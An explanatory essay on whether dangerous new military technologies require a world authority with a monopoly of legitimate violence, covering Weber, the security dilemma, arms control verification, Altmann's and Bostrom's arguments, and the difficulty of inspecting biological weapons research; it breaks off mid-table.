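# A world authority with a monopoly of legitimate violence as an answer to dangerous military technologies, and why armed forces resist inspection

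## What is a monopoly of legitimate violence, and why does nobody hold one for the whole world?

A body has a monopoly of legitimate violence when it alone is entitled to use force in a territory or to license its use. Modern states hold this monopoly within their borders, but no body holds one over the states themselves. A world authority, meaning a supranational body that can make and enforce binding rules on weapons everywhere, would change that. Some researchers argue that the most dangerous new military technologies will eventually require such an authority. They start by comparing how a state handles dangerous things inside its borders with how states handle weapons among themselves.

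### Weber's definition

The phrase goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the state by the means all states share, physical force, rather than by their purposes, since there is hardly a task that some state has not taken on. A state, he wrote, is a "human community that (successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. A security guard, for example, carries a gun with the state's permission. Weber called force a means specific to the state, but neither its normal nor its only one.

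Weber glossed "legitimate" as "considered to be legitimate", so the word describes what people believe and leaves open whether they are right. He named three grounds for such belief: old custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and trust in rules made by a lawful procedure. Legitimacy separates a state from a gang, which can be the strongest force in its district while residents still regard its demands as extortion. Jachtenfuchs (2005), in *The monopoly of legitimate force*, treats the monopoly and its legitimacy as separate elements, and adds that in Western states legitimacy gradually came to depend on law and democratic control. A world authority would need both elements, and superior force alone would not bring acceptance.

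States did not always have this position. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment to war and paid for the administration of his own land. Over centuries, princes took these means away from the vassals, in what Weber called a process of expropriation, until no official owned the weapons he controlled. By analogy, today's states would be the vassals of a world authority, which suggests that they too would have to be made to give up their arms.

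### How a state regulates a chemical plant

A plant that stores chlorine near a town must follow parliament's rules on tanks, valves and the distance to the nearest houses. The operator needs a licence before production starts. Inspectors visit routinely, and they may come uninvited if stock is missing from the books or a neighbour smells gas. If they find a serious violation, a prosecutor can bring the manager before a court, and if he ignores the court, the police can fetch him.

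Jürgen Altmann is a physicist at TU Dortmund University who has long worked on the control of new weapons. In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, Altmann (2026) describes civilian regulation as a system of laws, licences, far-reaching rights to inspect on suspicion, courts and jail. He writes that people broadly accept the intrusion for their own safety. Managers usually comply without a police visit because they know the police could come.

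The manager can accept this for two further reasons. His competitors must follow the same rules, so obeying does not leave him vulnerable to them. He also does not need the chlorine to defend himself against them, because the state protects him.

This pattern also holds across borders. Altmann (2017), in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, notes that most states co-operate on civilian standards and conventions and guarantee that firms in their jurisdiction comply, though economic competition causes some trouble. So international rules can work without a world police force. A rule on chlorine, for example, can work because each government enforces it with its own inspectors and courts, and no government believes its survival depends on breaking it.

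### Why the chain breaks for weapons

Unlike a chlorine leak, which is an accident, a weapon that kills is working as its designers intended. The government that would have to regulate weapons also buys them, and it orders, funds and protects military research. Altmann observes that no parliament above the state can decide on rules and no authority can enforce them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. The term means only that no authority stands above states. It does not imply disorder, since mail, trade and air traffic still cross borders every day.

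The United Nations Security Council comes closest to holding such a monopoly. Jachtenfuchs points out that it is the only body the UN Charter entitles to authorise force against a state, and its decisions can bind UN members. But it has no army and relies on groups of states to act. Each of its five permanent members can also veto a decision, so it cannot act against the United States, Russia or China, where most of the weapons research is done.

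A supranational organisation can bind even members that voted against a decision, while an intergovernmental one needs its members' consent. Both usually begin with a treaty that governments signed freely, and the difference shows when a member later disagrees. The European Union can pass many market rules by majority vote, and the courts of an outvoted country must apply them. NATO, the Western military alliance, acts only when all its members agree. The UN Security Council is supranational towards most countries and intergovernmental towards its five permanent members. Supranational power is therefore not unusual, but it has not extended to armed forces. A plan for an integrated European army failed in 1954, and Jachtenfuchs thought such an army would be as revolutionary as a Bavarian one.

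Realists and liberal theorists disagree about how strongly international norms restrain states under anarchy. In Jachtenfuchs's account, realists hold that a state whose survival is at stake respects only superior power, while liberal theorists see a slow growth of law that does restrain states. Jachtenfuchs finds some support for the liberal view in treaties against chemical weapons or landmines, which have made having such weapons more politically damaging, though a strong state can still choose to accept that damage. Neither school claims that anyone enforces international norms as a court enforces the chlorine rules.

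### The security dilemma

States have no police to call, so they keep armed forces. The political scientist John Herz called the result the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side without being united under a higher authority must worry about attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn, even if nobody wants war.

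Many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Within a country, by contrast, a person can put bars on the windows without giving law-abiding neighbours any reason for alarm. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew this contrast in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), using Britain and Germany before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the British overlooked the threat their own fleet posed, but the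 German navy was indeed meant for use against Britain. The security dilemma explains part of that arms race, and rivalry explains some of the rest.

The logic can be set out as a game between two states, A and B, each of which may arm or disarm. Jervis compares two versions. The Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau, is about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by exploiting a partner who co-operates. State A ranks the outcomes from best (1) to worst (4):

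| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 1 | 2 |
| A arms, B disarms | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| A disarms, B arms | 4 | 4 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, state A does better by arming whatever state B does. The Stag Hunt is more troubling, because both states prefer mutual disarmament to any other outcome and may still end up armed. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B disarming, *G* what A gains from mutual disarmament compared with being the only armed state, and *L* what A loses by being the only unarmed state compared with both being armed. A does better on average by disarming only if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. If the loss is ten times the gain, A must be more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure that B will disarm. A government that prefers mutual disarmament but is only 85 per cent sure its neighbour will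 disarm will therefore arm, even if the neighbour has the same preference.

Anything that raises *p* or lowers *L* makes restraint easier, and Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, represented here by *L*, drives the dilemma most strongly. States that are hard to conquer can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island, took a relaxed view of quarrels on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt that it could not. Anarchy therefore puts much more pressure on some states than on others, and it does not make arms races inevitable. An outside guarantor would also lower *L*. Jervis remarks that an international authority able to guarantee supplies would have removed one motive for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

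Governments sometimes reason this way on paper, and do it badly. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, neither would gain an advantage and both would be poorer. The memorandum recommended building, but it left out the possibility that neither side would build.

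### Arms control, the way out that needs no authority

In arms control, possible enemies agree to limit weapons or forces. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, lists it among several ways to seek peace by managing force, along with deterrence, a balance of power and putting force in the hands of a central authority. Unlike disarmament, which aims at fewer weapons as such, an arms control agreement may allow more of some weapon if that makes a crisis less likely to turn into war.

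The theory dates from around 1960, and its three classical goals are to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war comes anyway, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. These goals can conflict. For example, a cheap arsenal that an enemy could destroy in one surprise attack saves money but makes such an attack more likely. Altmann gives the first goal precedence for this reason, and Larsen says most security analysts do the same.

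All this depends on the consent of states, which can withdraw it, whereas the operator of a chlorine plant cannot opt out of the safety code. The United States withdrew in 2019 from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles after Russia had violated it (American Academy of Arts & Sciences, 2024). Both countries then left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, and in 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending New START, the treaty that limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START was due to expire in February 2026, and a month before that date Foedit (2026), in *Nuclear Futures*, saw no concrete successor on the horizon.

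Preventive arms control applies the same idea to weapons that armed forces do not yet have. A weapon goes through research, development and testing before a military acquires it, and a preventive agreement intervenes at one of these stages. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid development as well as use, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons. These agreements were successes, but they did not slow the general advance of military technology. In *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, Altmann (2020) suspects that states which felt threatened trusted their own strength more than co-operation, as one would expect from the security dilemma.

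No court will catch a state that cheats on an agreement, so the parties must be able to do so themselves. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. Altmann argues that without it, each side suspects the other of cheating and so has a motive to cheat first. In the game above, verification raises *p*, and it also lowers *L* if it exposes a violation early enough. The least intrusive kind uses national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors, which need no co-operation from the state being monitored. In the early 1960s, two American satellite images taken a year apart revealed a new Soviet missile site under construction at Yur'ya. Detecting smaller objects requires inspectors on the ground. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to visit storage sites and chemical factories and take samples. The Biological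 Weapons Convention has no verification system, and an attempt to add one failed in 2001. On-site inspection conflicts with military secrecy because evidence of compliance can also show an enemy where to strike.

### Two meanings of military necessity

Armed forces that want to be exempt from such arrangements often appeal to necessity, a word with two meanings. One comes from the law of war, where military necessity permits the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, provided that the law does not otherwise forbid it. The principle therefore does not exempt anyone from the law. A commander may destroy a bridge that enemy troops are using, but may not shoot prisoners because guarding them is inconvenient.

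The military necessity argument is the political claim that national defence requires a weapon, a research programme or its secrecy, so limits and inspections must not apply. Governments make it mostly in peacetime. Altmann observes that states justify military uses of new technology by "highest national interests". The dispute over a world authority concerns this argument, not the law-of-war principle of military necessity. The argument is not always a pretext, since a state with a dangerous neighbour and no police to call does need a defence. But governments decide on their own claims that they need a weapon, whereas a plant manager who says he cannot do without a leaking tank has to convince a judge.

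## Why do some researchers say that new weapons technologies require a world authority?

Arms control depends on verifying that states comply. In a 2013 lecture, *Revolutionary Technologies and International Security*, Altmann argued that new technology will require more intrusive verification than armed forces are likely to accept, so responsibility for security may have to pass to a world authority. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that civilisation might not survive some future inventions without much stronger policing and global governance.

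### From small weapons to a world monopoly

Altmann's argument has six steps:

1. New weapons technologies are becoming smaller, cheaper and easier to obtain, and many are dual use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military purposes.
2. Verifying limits on such technologies will require inspections at any time and in any place, in nearly all countries.
3. Armed forces prepare to win wars, and for this they need secrecy about their technology, plans and weak points.
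4. Armed forces and their governments will therefore probably refuse such inspections.
5. Without verified limits, the security dilemma will drive states into unregulated arms races.
6. The alternative is for states to organise security among themselves as each already does at home, with a monopoly of legitimate violence held by a democratised United Nations.

Some of the small weapons already existed in 2013. The Switchblade, an American missile weighing 2.5 kilograms with its launcher, could fly for ten minutes and hit a target 10 kilometres away. A camera drone built for the Pentagon's research agency weighed 19 grams. Researchers had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. DNA synthesisers and 3D printers are general-purpose machines, and their software and raw materials determine whether they make something harmless or a weapon. Firms that sell synthetic DNA screen orders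 for dangerous sequences, but this does not stop someone who owns a synthesiser from making those sequences.

Satellites cannot show what a laboratory is growing or what a 3D printer has made, and a treaty cannot list every site to inspect if any small workshop might do the forbidden work. Altmann therefore thought that some limits would need any-time, any-site inspection, under which inspectors could visit any place at short notice and the host could not refuse. He did not say this of every new weapon. For example, inspectors at military sites could still check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles.

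He asked whether armed forces could keep enough secrets to prepare for war while inspectors went everywhere and analysed what they found. He wrote that states should conclude the agreements if they accepted such inspections, but he thought they were unlikely to accept them. Companies would also fear industrial espionage, and citizens would fear for their privacy.

Altmann expected that if states refused inspection and nothing else changed, extreme dangers would begin in perhaps two decades, or the early 2030s. A government might blame the wrong country for a cyberattack, and automated systems might then retaliate with real weapons. Swarms of small drones might disrupt nuclear bases, or a state might hide tiny robots inside an enemy's equipment in peacetime. Codes of conduct for scientists would help a little, but he did not expect them to stop military innovation while states feared one another.

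Under the alternative, states would voluntarily give up part of their sovereignty, and international criminal law would apply inside their borders. Altmann acknowledged that many people call this illusory, but replied that the idea has a long history, including the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for nuclear weapons, and that the United Nations, the European Union and international tribunals are first steps. He also thought that economic ties had left states with little to gain from a large war. He presented the argument as a sketch for other disciplines to work out.

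A government that will not admit inspectors is unlikely to hand over its army, which is a much bigger sacrifice. The best answer to this objection is that military secrecy has a purpose only while a state must be ready to fight. A state that a reliable authority protects has less to hide, just as the manager of a chlorine plant has no military reason to keep inspectors out. But until that protection exists, each government has the same reason as before to keep its secrets. The argument for a world authority therefore gives states a reason to want one but does not show that they could create it.

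### How Altmann's position changed

The idea first appeared at the end of *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005), a study of the military uses of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is the engineering of structures up to about 100 nanometres in size, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Altmann recommended preventive limits in seven areas, including tiny sensors, small robots and metal-free firearms, and thought that on-site inspections could verify many of them.

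In his closing pages he argued that if the only inspections that could contain a new technology would also stop armed forces from doing their job, then national armed forces can no longer reliably provide security. For the longer term, he proposed strengthening international institutions and criminal law, moving "towards an international monopoly of legitimate force", while states gradually reduced their reliance on armies. The abstract of his 2006 book on the subject, as reproduced by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, is milder. It calls for "very intense inspection rights and criminal law" in the long term but does not mention a monopoly of force.

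The 2013 lecture was bolder, because it named the United Nations as the holder of the monopoly and presented a choice between two futures. In his 2020 policy brief, Altmann kept the claim about inspections and added that verification would require extensive monitoring of data traffic. But he now asked the United States, Russia and China to accept that none of them can be secure for long by threatening the others, and no longer asked for a world monopoly. He argued that the United States should move first and stop seeking military-technological superiority, since it spent around 70 billion dollars a year on military research and development, nearly two thirds of the world total. He admitted that this "may seem naïve and utopian", but doubted that anything less comprehensive could work.

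In his 2026 article, Altmann still described the absence of an authority with a monopoly of violence as the root of the problem. The remedies he discussed were assessment of military technologies by independent scientists and preventive arms control by agreement. He called the political situation extremely unfavourable and wanted the research done now so that it would be ready if the situation improved. Neither of these later texts retracts the 2013 argument, but both contain proposals that existing governments could carry out without creating an authority above themselves.

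### Warning times

Much of the 2020 brief concerns speed. A weapon's travel time is the longest warning a defender can get, because nobody can detect an attack before it starts. A subsonic cruise missile flies at about 0.3 kilometres per second, so it takes some 5,000 seconds, or a little over 80 minutes, to cover 1,500 kilometres. A hypersonic cruise missile flies at five to eight times the speed of sound and covers the same distance in 9 to 15 minutes. Altmann gives these typical times:

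| Weapon | Distance | Time from launch to target |
|---|---|---|
| Subsonic cruise missile | 1,500 km | 80 minutes |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | 12,000 km | 48 minutes |
| Supersonic fighter-bomber | 1,500 km | 30 to 50 minutes |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 10,000 km | 33 minutes |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | 3,000 km | 17 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 1,500 km | 9 to 15 minutes |
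| Short-range supersonic missile | 10 km | 7 to 20 seconds |
| Cyberattack prepared in advance | any | seconds |

A defender's useful warning time can be much shorter than the weapon's travel time. A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle into space, and the vehicle then glides through the upper atmosphere. It is not much faster than a ballistic missile, but it can steer, so the defender learns late where it is going. Two fleets of autonomous weapons facing each other would have only seconds to react. Remote control by a human adds a few seconds' delay, so commanders would have a strong reason to let software decide, and a false alarm could then start a war.

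The table gives good reason to think that an unregulated arms race would be dangerous. It is weaker evidence for a world authority, because speed and concealment are different problems. Missile submarines already threatened targets at short notice during the Cold War. Altmann himself writes that traditional arms control and verification can work for hypersonic missiles, missile defence and space weapons. He sees autonomous weapons, cyber operations and general-purpose technologies such as synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as harder cases. The case for a world authority therefore has to rest mainly on technologies that are hard to find.

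### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

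The semi-anarchic default condition has three defining features. States cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve co-operation problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

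He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make civilisation vulnerable:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. In his thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. If missile submarines were easy to track, for example, a nuclear power might survive by striking first, and its rival would know this.
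- Type 2b, "worse global warming": very many people each gain from an action that does slight damage, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": the technology has a hidden risk that nobody notices in time. Bostrom recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which American scientists expected to yield 6 megatons and which yielded 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

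Bostrom considers four responses and thinks that two of them offer only limited protection. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little if mass destruction were easy, since a handful of killers may be enough. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This leaves preventive policing, which would let a state intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states co-operate even when they have powerful reasons to cheat.

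Each remedy addresses a threat that the other does not. Perfect surveillance at home would not stop a government from launching a first strike, because the government itself would run the surveillance, and global governance without policing would not stop a lone attacker. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that software monitors all day. He calculates that this would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost 140 dollars per person per year.

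He does not recommend building such a system. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says almost nothing about the dangers of global surveillance or strong global governance, such as tyranny, and warns readers not to infer from this that the dangers are small.

### What the comparison adds

The arms races that Altmann fears belong to Bostrom's type 2a. His lecture also mentions "molecular hackers" who spread unknown diseases, which is a type 1 threat. A democratised United Nations that replaced national armies would deal with the arms races, but it would not remove the threat from a person with a DNA synthesiser. Altmann saw part of this problem. He said that even inside democratic states, the regulation of revolutionary technologies approaches its limits if citizens are to keep their liberties.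 A world authority might therefore disarm every army and still need intrusive police powers over civilians.

This danger depends on how much an individual can do without a state. Altmann pointed out that terrorists have limited money, few engineers, few places to test weapons, and police forces pursuing them. They would get many sophisticated weapons only after a state had developed them, so limits on states would also restrain terrorists. That reasoning is sound for guided missiles but much weaker for a pathogen that a small team can make with ordinary equipment.

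Bostrom says less about inspection than Altmann, who argues that treaties may fail because inspection conflicts with military secrecy. Bostrom starts from the broader observation that the world lacks a reliable way to make states co-operate on vital security matters, so his argument is more general and harder to test against the record of actual treaties. The concern is older than either writer. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Bertrand Russell expressed an early version of it in a 1945 speech on the atomic bomb in the House of Lords.

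### Criticism of the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the idea in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), before the journal version appeared. He doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to scenarios such as easy nukes, and warned against relying too much on governance. The doubt about the trend is hard to settle. Each harmless invention is weak evidence against a black ball but gives little reason to expect that the next invention will be harmless too, and a civilisation that had drawn a black ball might not survive to record it. Whether to accept large sacrifices now therefore depends heavily on how likely one thought the danger was to begin with.

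In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look like a random draw. He argues that each technology grows out of earlier ones in steps that engineers can explain, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and identify dangerous branches in advance. Similarly, a mechanic who understands how a car fits together can find the failed part among thousands without replacing the whole car or monitoring every part.

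Bostrom anticipated some of this. He allows that there might be hints of a technology's dangers before it is invented, and that some technologies might be linked, so that inventing one leads to others. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he regards this as a way to gain time, not a general solution. His story of easy nukes suggests that a detailed public map of dangerous technologies could help the people it was meant to stop. In the story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how simple a bomb would be and cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why.

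Ćirković's other objection is that the number of people who would use a black ball is not fixed. He argues that totalitarian rule helps to create them by brutalising its victims and feeding destructive ideologies. Surveillance and policing could add to this radicalisation even if the authorities meant well. His main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a character invites an alien invasion after Maoist Red Guards kill her father. A fictional case is not evidence of how often this happens. Even so, a remedy that increases the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might leave it less safe. Ćirković does not reject Bostrom's hypothesis and presents his proposals as additions to the framework.

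### Facts, forecasts and missing options

Several of Altmann's claims are empirical, including those about whether weapons are shrinking, whether laboratories and armies use the same machines, and how much armed forces keep secret. How much access an inspector needs is largely a technical question, and the answer depends on the weapon. A satellite may be enough to monitor a missile silo, while verifying a ban on a new biochemical agent may require samples from ordinary laboratories.

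The claim that armed forces will refuse inspection is a forecast about politics. The conflict between secrecy and transparency gives it some support, but Altmann's survey of earlier treaties includes one from 1987 under which the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors stay permanently at missile factories. His expectation of unregulated arms races is also a forecast, and the two superpowers have agreed to partial limits before without anything close to a world authority. In the 2026 article, Altmann describes how scientists' warnings about missile defence contributed to the 1972 treaty, in which both countries strictly limited their defences. They limited long-range missiles only moderately and did not prevent missiles with several warheads.

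Altmann's other writings include several possibilities beyond the two futures in the lecture. In 2005 Altmann noted that the United States was spending 4 to 10 times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, so it could hold back for years without falling behind, and states could use that time to negotiate. He also thought that a rule requiring a human to decide when an autonomous weapon fires would be worth having even though no inspector could verify it beforehand. Most of the law of war works this way, since others can judge a soldier's conduct only afterward. States could also verify limits on large weapons, slow a few dangerous lines of research, or look for inspection methods that reveal less.

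A supporter of a world authority can fairly reply that all of these options last only as long as the great powers want them to. In 2020 Altmann could offer only a reasonable hope that Russia and China would follow if the United States gave up its pursuit of superiority. But a democratised United Nations with a monopoly of force could not be created unless the same three governments agreed, and it would require much more of them than a treaty does.

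## What would inspectors have to see to verify limits on weapons research?

To verify a limit on research, inspectors may have to enter laboratories, take samples and ask scientists what their work is for. Altmann's argument for a world authority rests on the claim that more and more limits will need such access. Whether they will depends on what a treaty limits and how much each verification method can show.

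### From satellites to inspection anywhere

Satellites and other remote sensors are the least intrusive means of inspection, and they work well for verifying limits on things that are large or loud. Altmann's 2013 lecture includes an American intelligence photograph from 1984 of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction in a Ukrainian shipyard. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests has a worldwide network of instruments that detect tremors, sound waves in the sea and the air, and radioactive particles.

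In a data exchange, governments tell one another what they have and where they keep it. A declaration proves little by itself, because a government can lie, but it gives the others something to check. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to declare their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants every year, according to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

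Inspectors can go a step further by counting weapons at declared sites. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, states exchanged data every year on their tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and hosts learned only at short notice which sites inspectors would visit. Counting helps verify limits on the number of large weapons, because an undeclared tank in a barracks is evidence of a breach.

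Inspectors can also stay permanently at a factory's gates, as they did at missile plants under the American-Soviet treaties of 1987 and 1991. They check what comes out without watching all the work inside. This supports limits on production if the product is too big to smuggle out.

A drum of liquid may look the same whether it holds a pesticide or a nerve agent, so limits on substances require samples and analysis. This is riskier for the host, because the analysis can also reveal a commercial recipe. Software is more sensitive still. Altmann thought limiting offensive cyber operations would require checks on the programs inside cyber-warfare units. An army that opened its attack software to inspectors would show them which weaknesses it had found in other countries' systems. It could also change the software after they left.

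The most intrusive method is to let inspectors search anywhere for weapons research small enough to fit in a garage, and it affects many people who have nothing to do with armed forces.

### Which limits Altmann thinks inspectors could check

In the same lecture, Altmann listed possible limits and asked what each would require. Some were his own proposals or those of a committee of scientists he had helped found. Others illustrated how the demands on inspectors grow.

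| Possible limit | What verification would require |
|---|---|
| No armed uncrewed vehicles | Visits to military sites; verifiable |
| Limits on remotely controlled armed vehicles | Visits to military sites; verifiable |
| No attacks by armed vehicles acting autonomously | Not verifiable |
| No sensor systems smaller than 3 to 5 cm | Visits to military sites, later with magnifying equipment; verifiable |
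| No missiles smaller than 20 to 50 cm | The same; verifiable |
| No mobile devices smaller than 20 to 50 cm | The same; verifiable |
| No biological weapons work in traditional institutions | Visits and samples in military, industrial and research laboratories |
| No new selective biochemical agents from cheap, small equipment | Inspection anywhere |
| No portable 3D printers used to make small weapons | Inspection anywhere |
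| A ban or limit on offensive cyber operations | Checks on software in cyber-warfare units |
| At most 15,000 armed robots of 2 to 20 cm each for the United States, Russia and China | Inspection anywhere; "extremely difficult to check" |
| At most 150,000 armed robots of 0.5 mm to 2 cm each for the same three countries | Inspection anywhere; "extremely difficult to check" |

Many of the verifiable limits concern size because, as Altmann's 2005 study explains, an inspector can see how long a missile is but cannot see how its guidance works without taking it apart. At the time, portable anti-aircraft missiles were about 1.5 metres long, so a ban on anything shorter than half a metre would have stopped a new class of weapon without taking existing weapons away from armies. The ban would have needed few civilian exemptions, mainly for fireworks and the rockets that carry a lifeline to a stranded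 ship.

The microrobots are also small, but the proposal would limit their number to 150,000 rather than ban them. Inspectors could prove a breach of a complete ban by finding a single missile in a crate, but finding a crate of 1,000 microrobots wouldn't show that a country had exceeded its limit. They would have to find nearly all the crates in the country to know whether the total was too high. Limits on tanks are easier to check because there are far fewer tanks and they are hard to hide.

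Limits on the small systems are only partly verifiable. Inspectors who visit barracks and test ranges can find a weapon that soldiers store and train with, but they will miss a few prototypes in a rented workshop. Article 36 (2017), a British disarmament organisation, warned that metal-free firearms and miniaturised weapons might escape existing verification techniques. Altmann's 2005 study proposed that the ban on small mobile devices also cover civilians, with narrow exceptions for uses such as surgery and pipe inspection. Inspectors would then need access to industry, police agencies and biological laboratories, where someone might be fitting electronics to insects.

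An inspection visit cannot establish that a weapon will never choose its own targets, because autonomy is not visible from outside and an operator could load the necessary program while the aircraft is in flight. In his 2017 lecture, Altmann described a way to investigate suspicious attacks. Each weapon would record its sensor, communication and control data, and digital fingerprints of the records would expose tampering. A treaty organisation could then demand the records and check whether a person made the decision to attack. This might deter a government that expects to be held accountable, but it would provide evidence only after an attack.

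### Why research is harder to verify than deployment

An army that deploys a weapon has to produce it in quantity, store it, and train people to use it. Each of these activities leaves evidence that inspectors can find, while research may need only a room and a few specialists.

How easy weapons research is to detect depends on the weapon. Teaching material from EUNPDC, a European network of institutes working on non-proliferation, compares nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Nuclear programmes produce distinctive signs that sensors can detect from far away. A chemical arsenal large enough to matter in war needs industrial plants and big stockpiles, which are visible from above. Biological programmes have few features that are both unique to offensive work and easy for outsiders to detect. The work that leads to a biological munition can look much like the work that leads to a vaccine,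 even though the finished products are easy to tell apart.

Biodefence laboratories show why limits on weapons research are hard to verify. A country that wants vaccines and detectors has to study the diseases an enemy might use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) looked at several sensitive experiments and found that a defensive reason could be given for all of them, which made them lawful. That left the question of who would later use the results and for what, which an inspector cannot answer even with access to the whole laboratory.

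Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a state may develop or keep biological agents depends on their purpose. The kind and amount must make sense for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The British had also wanted suspicious research to be open to international investigation.

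In 1970 Leitenberg tried to find characteristics that separate offensive from defensive research. He concluded that this was perhaps possible, but that judging a single experiment depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the national programme it belonged to. He admitted that this was circular, since inspectors would be examining the experiments in order to judge the programme.

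American policy had the same ambiguity. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the government's internal decision still allowed research into offensive aspects where defence required it. In 2002 the Defense Department told the public that the country had "ceased all offensive biological research" in 1969. Leitenberg asks on what basis the United States could then call another country's research offensive.

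In May 2002 a senior American official, John Bolton, accused Cuba of "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but offered no evidence. The secretary of state, Colin Powell, then said that the charge concerned Cuba's capacity for such research, not actual weapons. Leitenberg replies that the same could probably be said of every country in Europe. Fidel Castro declared Cuba's institutes open, and in October a group arranged by a Washington think tank visited nine facilities in three days, including only five of the eleven relevant institutes that Cuba had reported in connection with the convention. Nobody had planned the trip as an inspection, and it could not settle whether the accusation was true. Even a thorough inspection would have found microbes and fermenters with lawful uses, and the inspectors would still have had to decide what the Cubans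 meant to do with them.

Declarations help only if they are complete. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects close to the line between defence and attack. The United States had not listed them in its voluntary declarations, and openDemocracy observes that this omission did little to calm suspicion. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) describes legally binding, politically binding and voluntary arrangements for compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and calls verification the elusive fourth layer. Negotiators failed to add it in 2001. In December 2022 the member states set up a working group with verification on its agenda, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper from the Geneva policy institute GCSP.

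Inspectors can still detect biological weapons, because large-scale production, filled munitions and field tests are much harder to explain as defence than a laboratory experiment is. They are therefore more likely to catch a programme late than early, which is a problem for arms control meant to prevent weapons from being developed.

### Distinguishability and integration

So far the difficulty has been finding enough evidence, but inspectors may also find too much. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, connects the two problems using two variables.

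Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian ends. It depends on the technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour. When military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely.

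Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When integration is high, closer inspection does more damage to a country's security because it exposes more military secrets. An inspector who enters a drone factory to check a ban on armed drones may learn about the weak points of other drones, see unrelated equipment stored nearby, or work out how many drones the country could build in a war. Nuclear plants are important but fairly separate from the rest of the armed forces, so inspecting them reveals little about tanks or aircraft.

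The two variables give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
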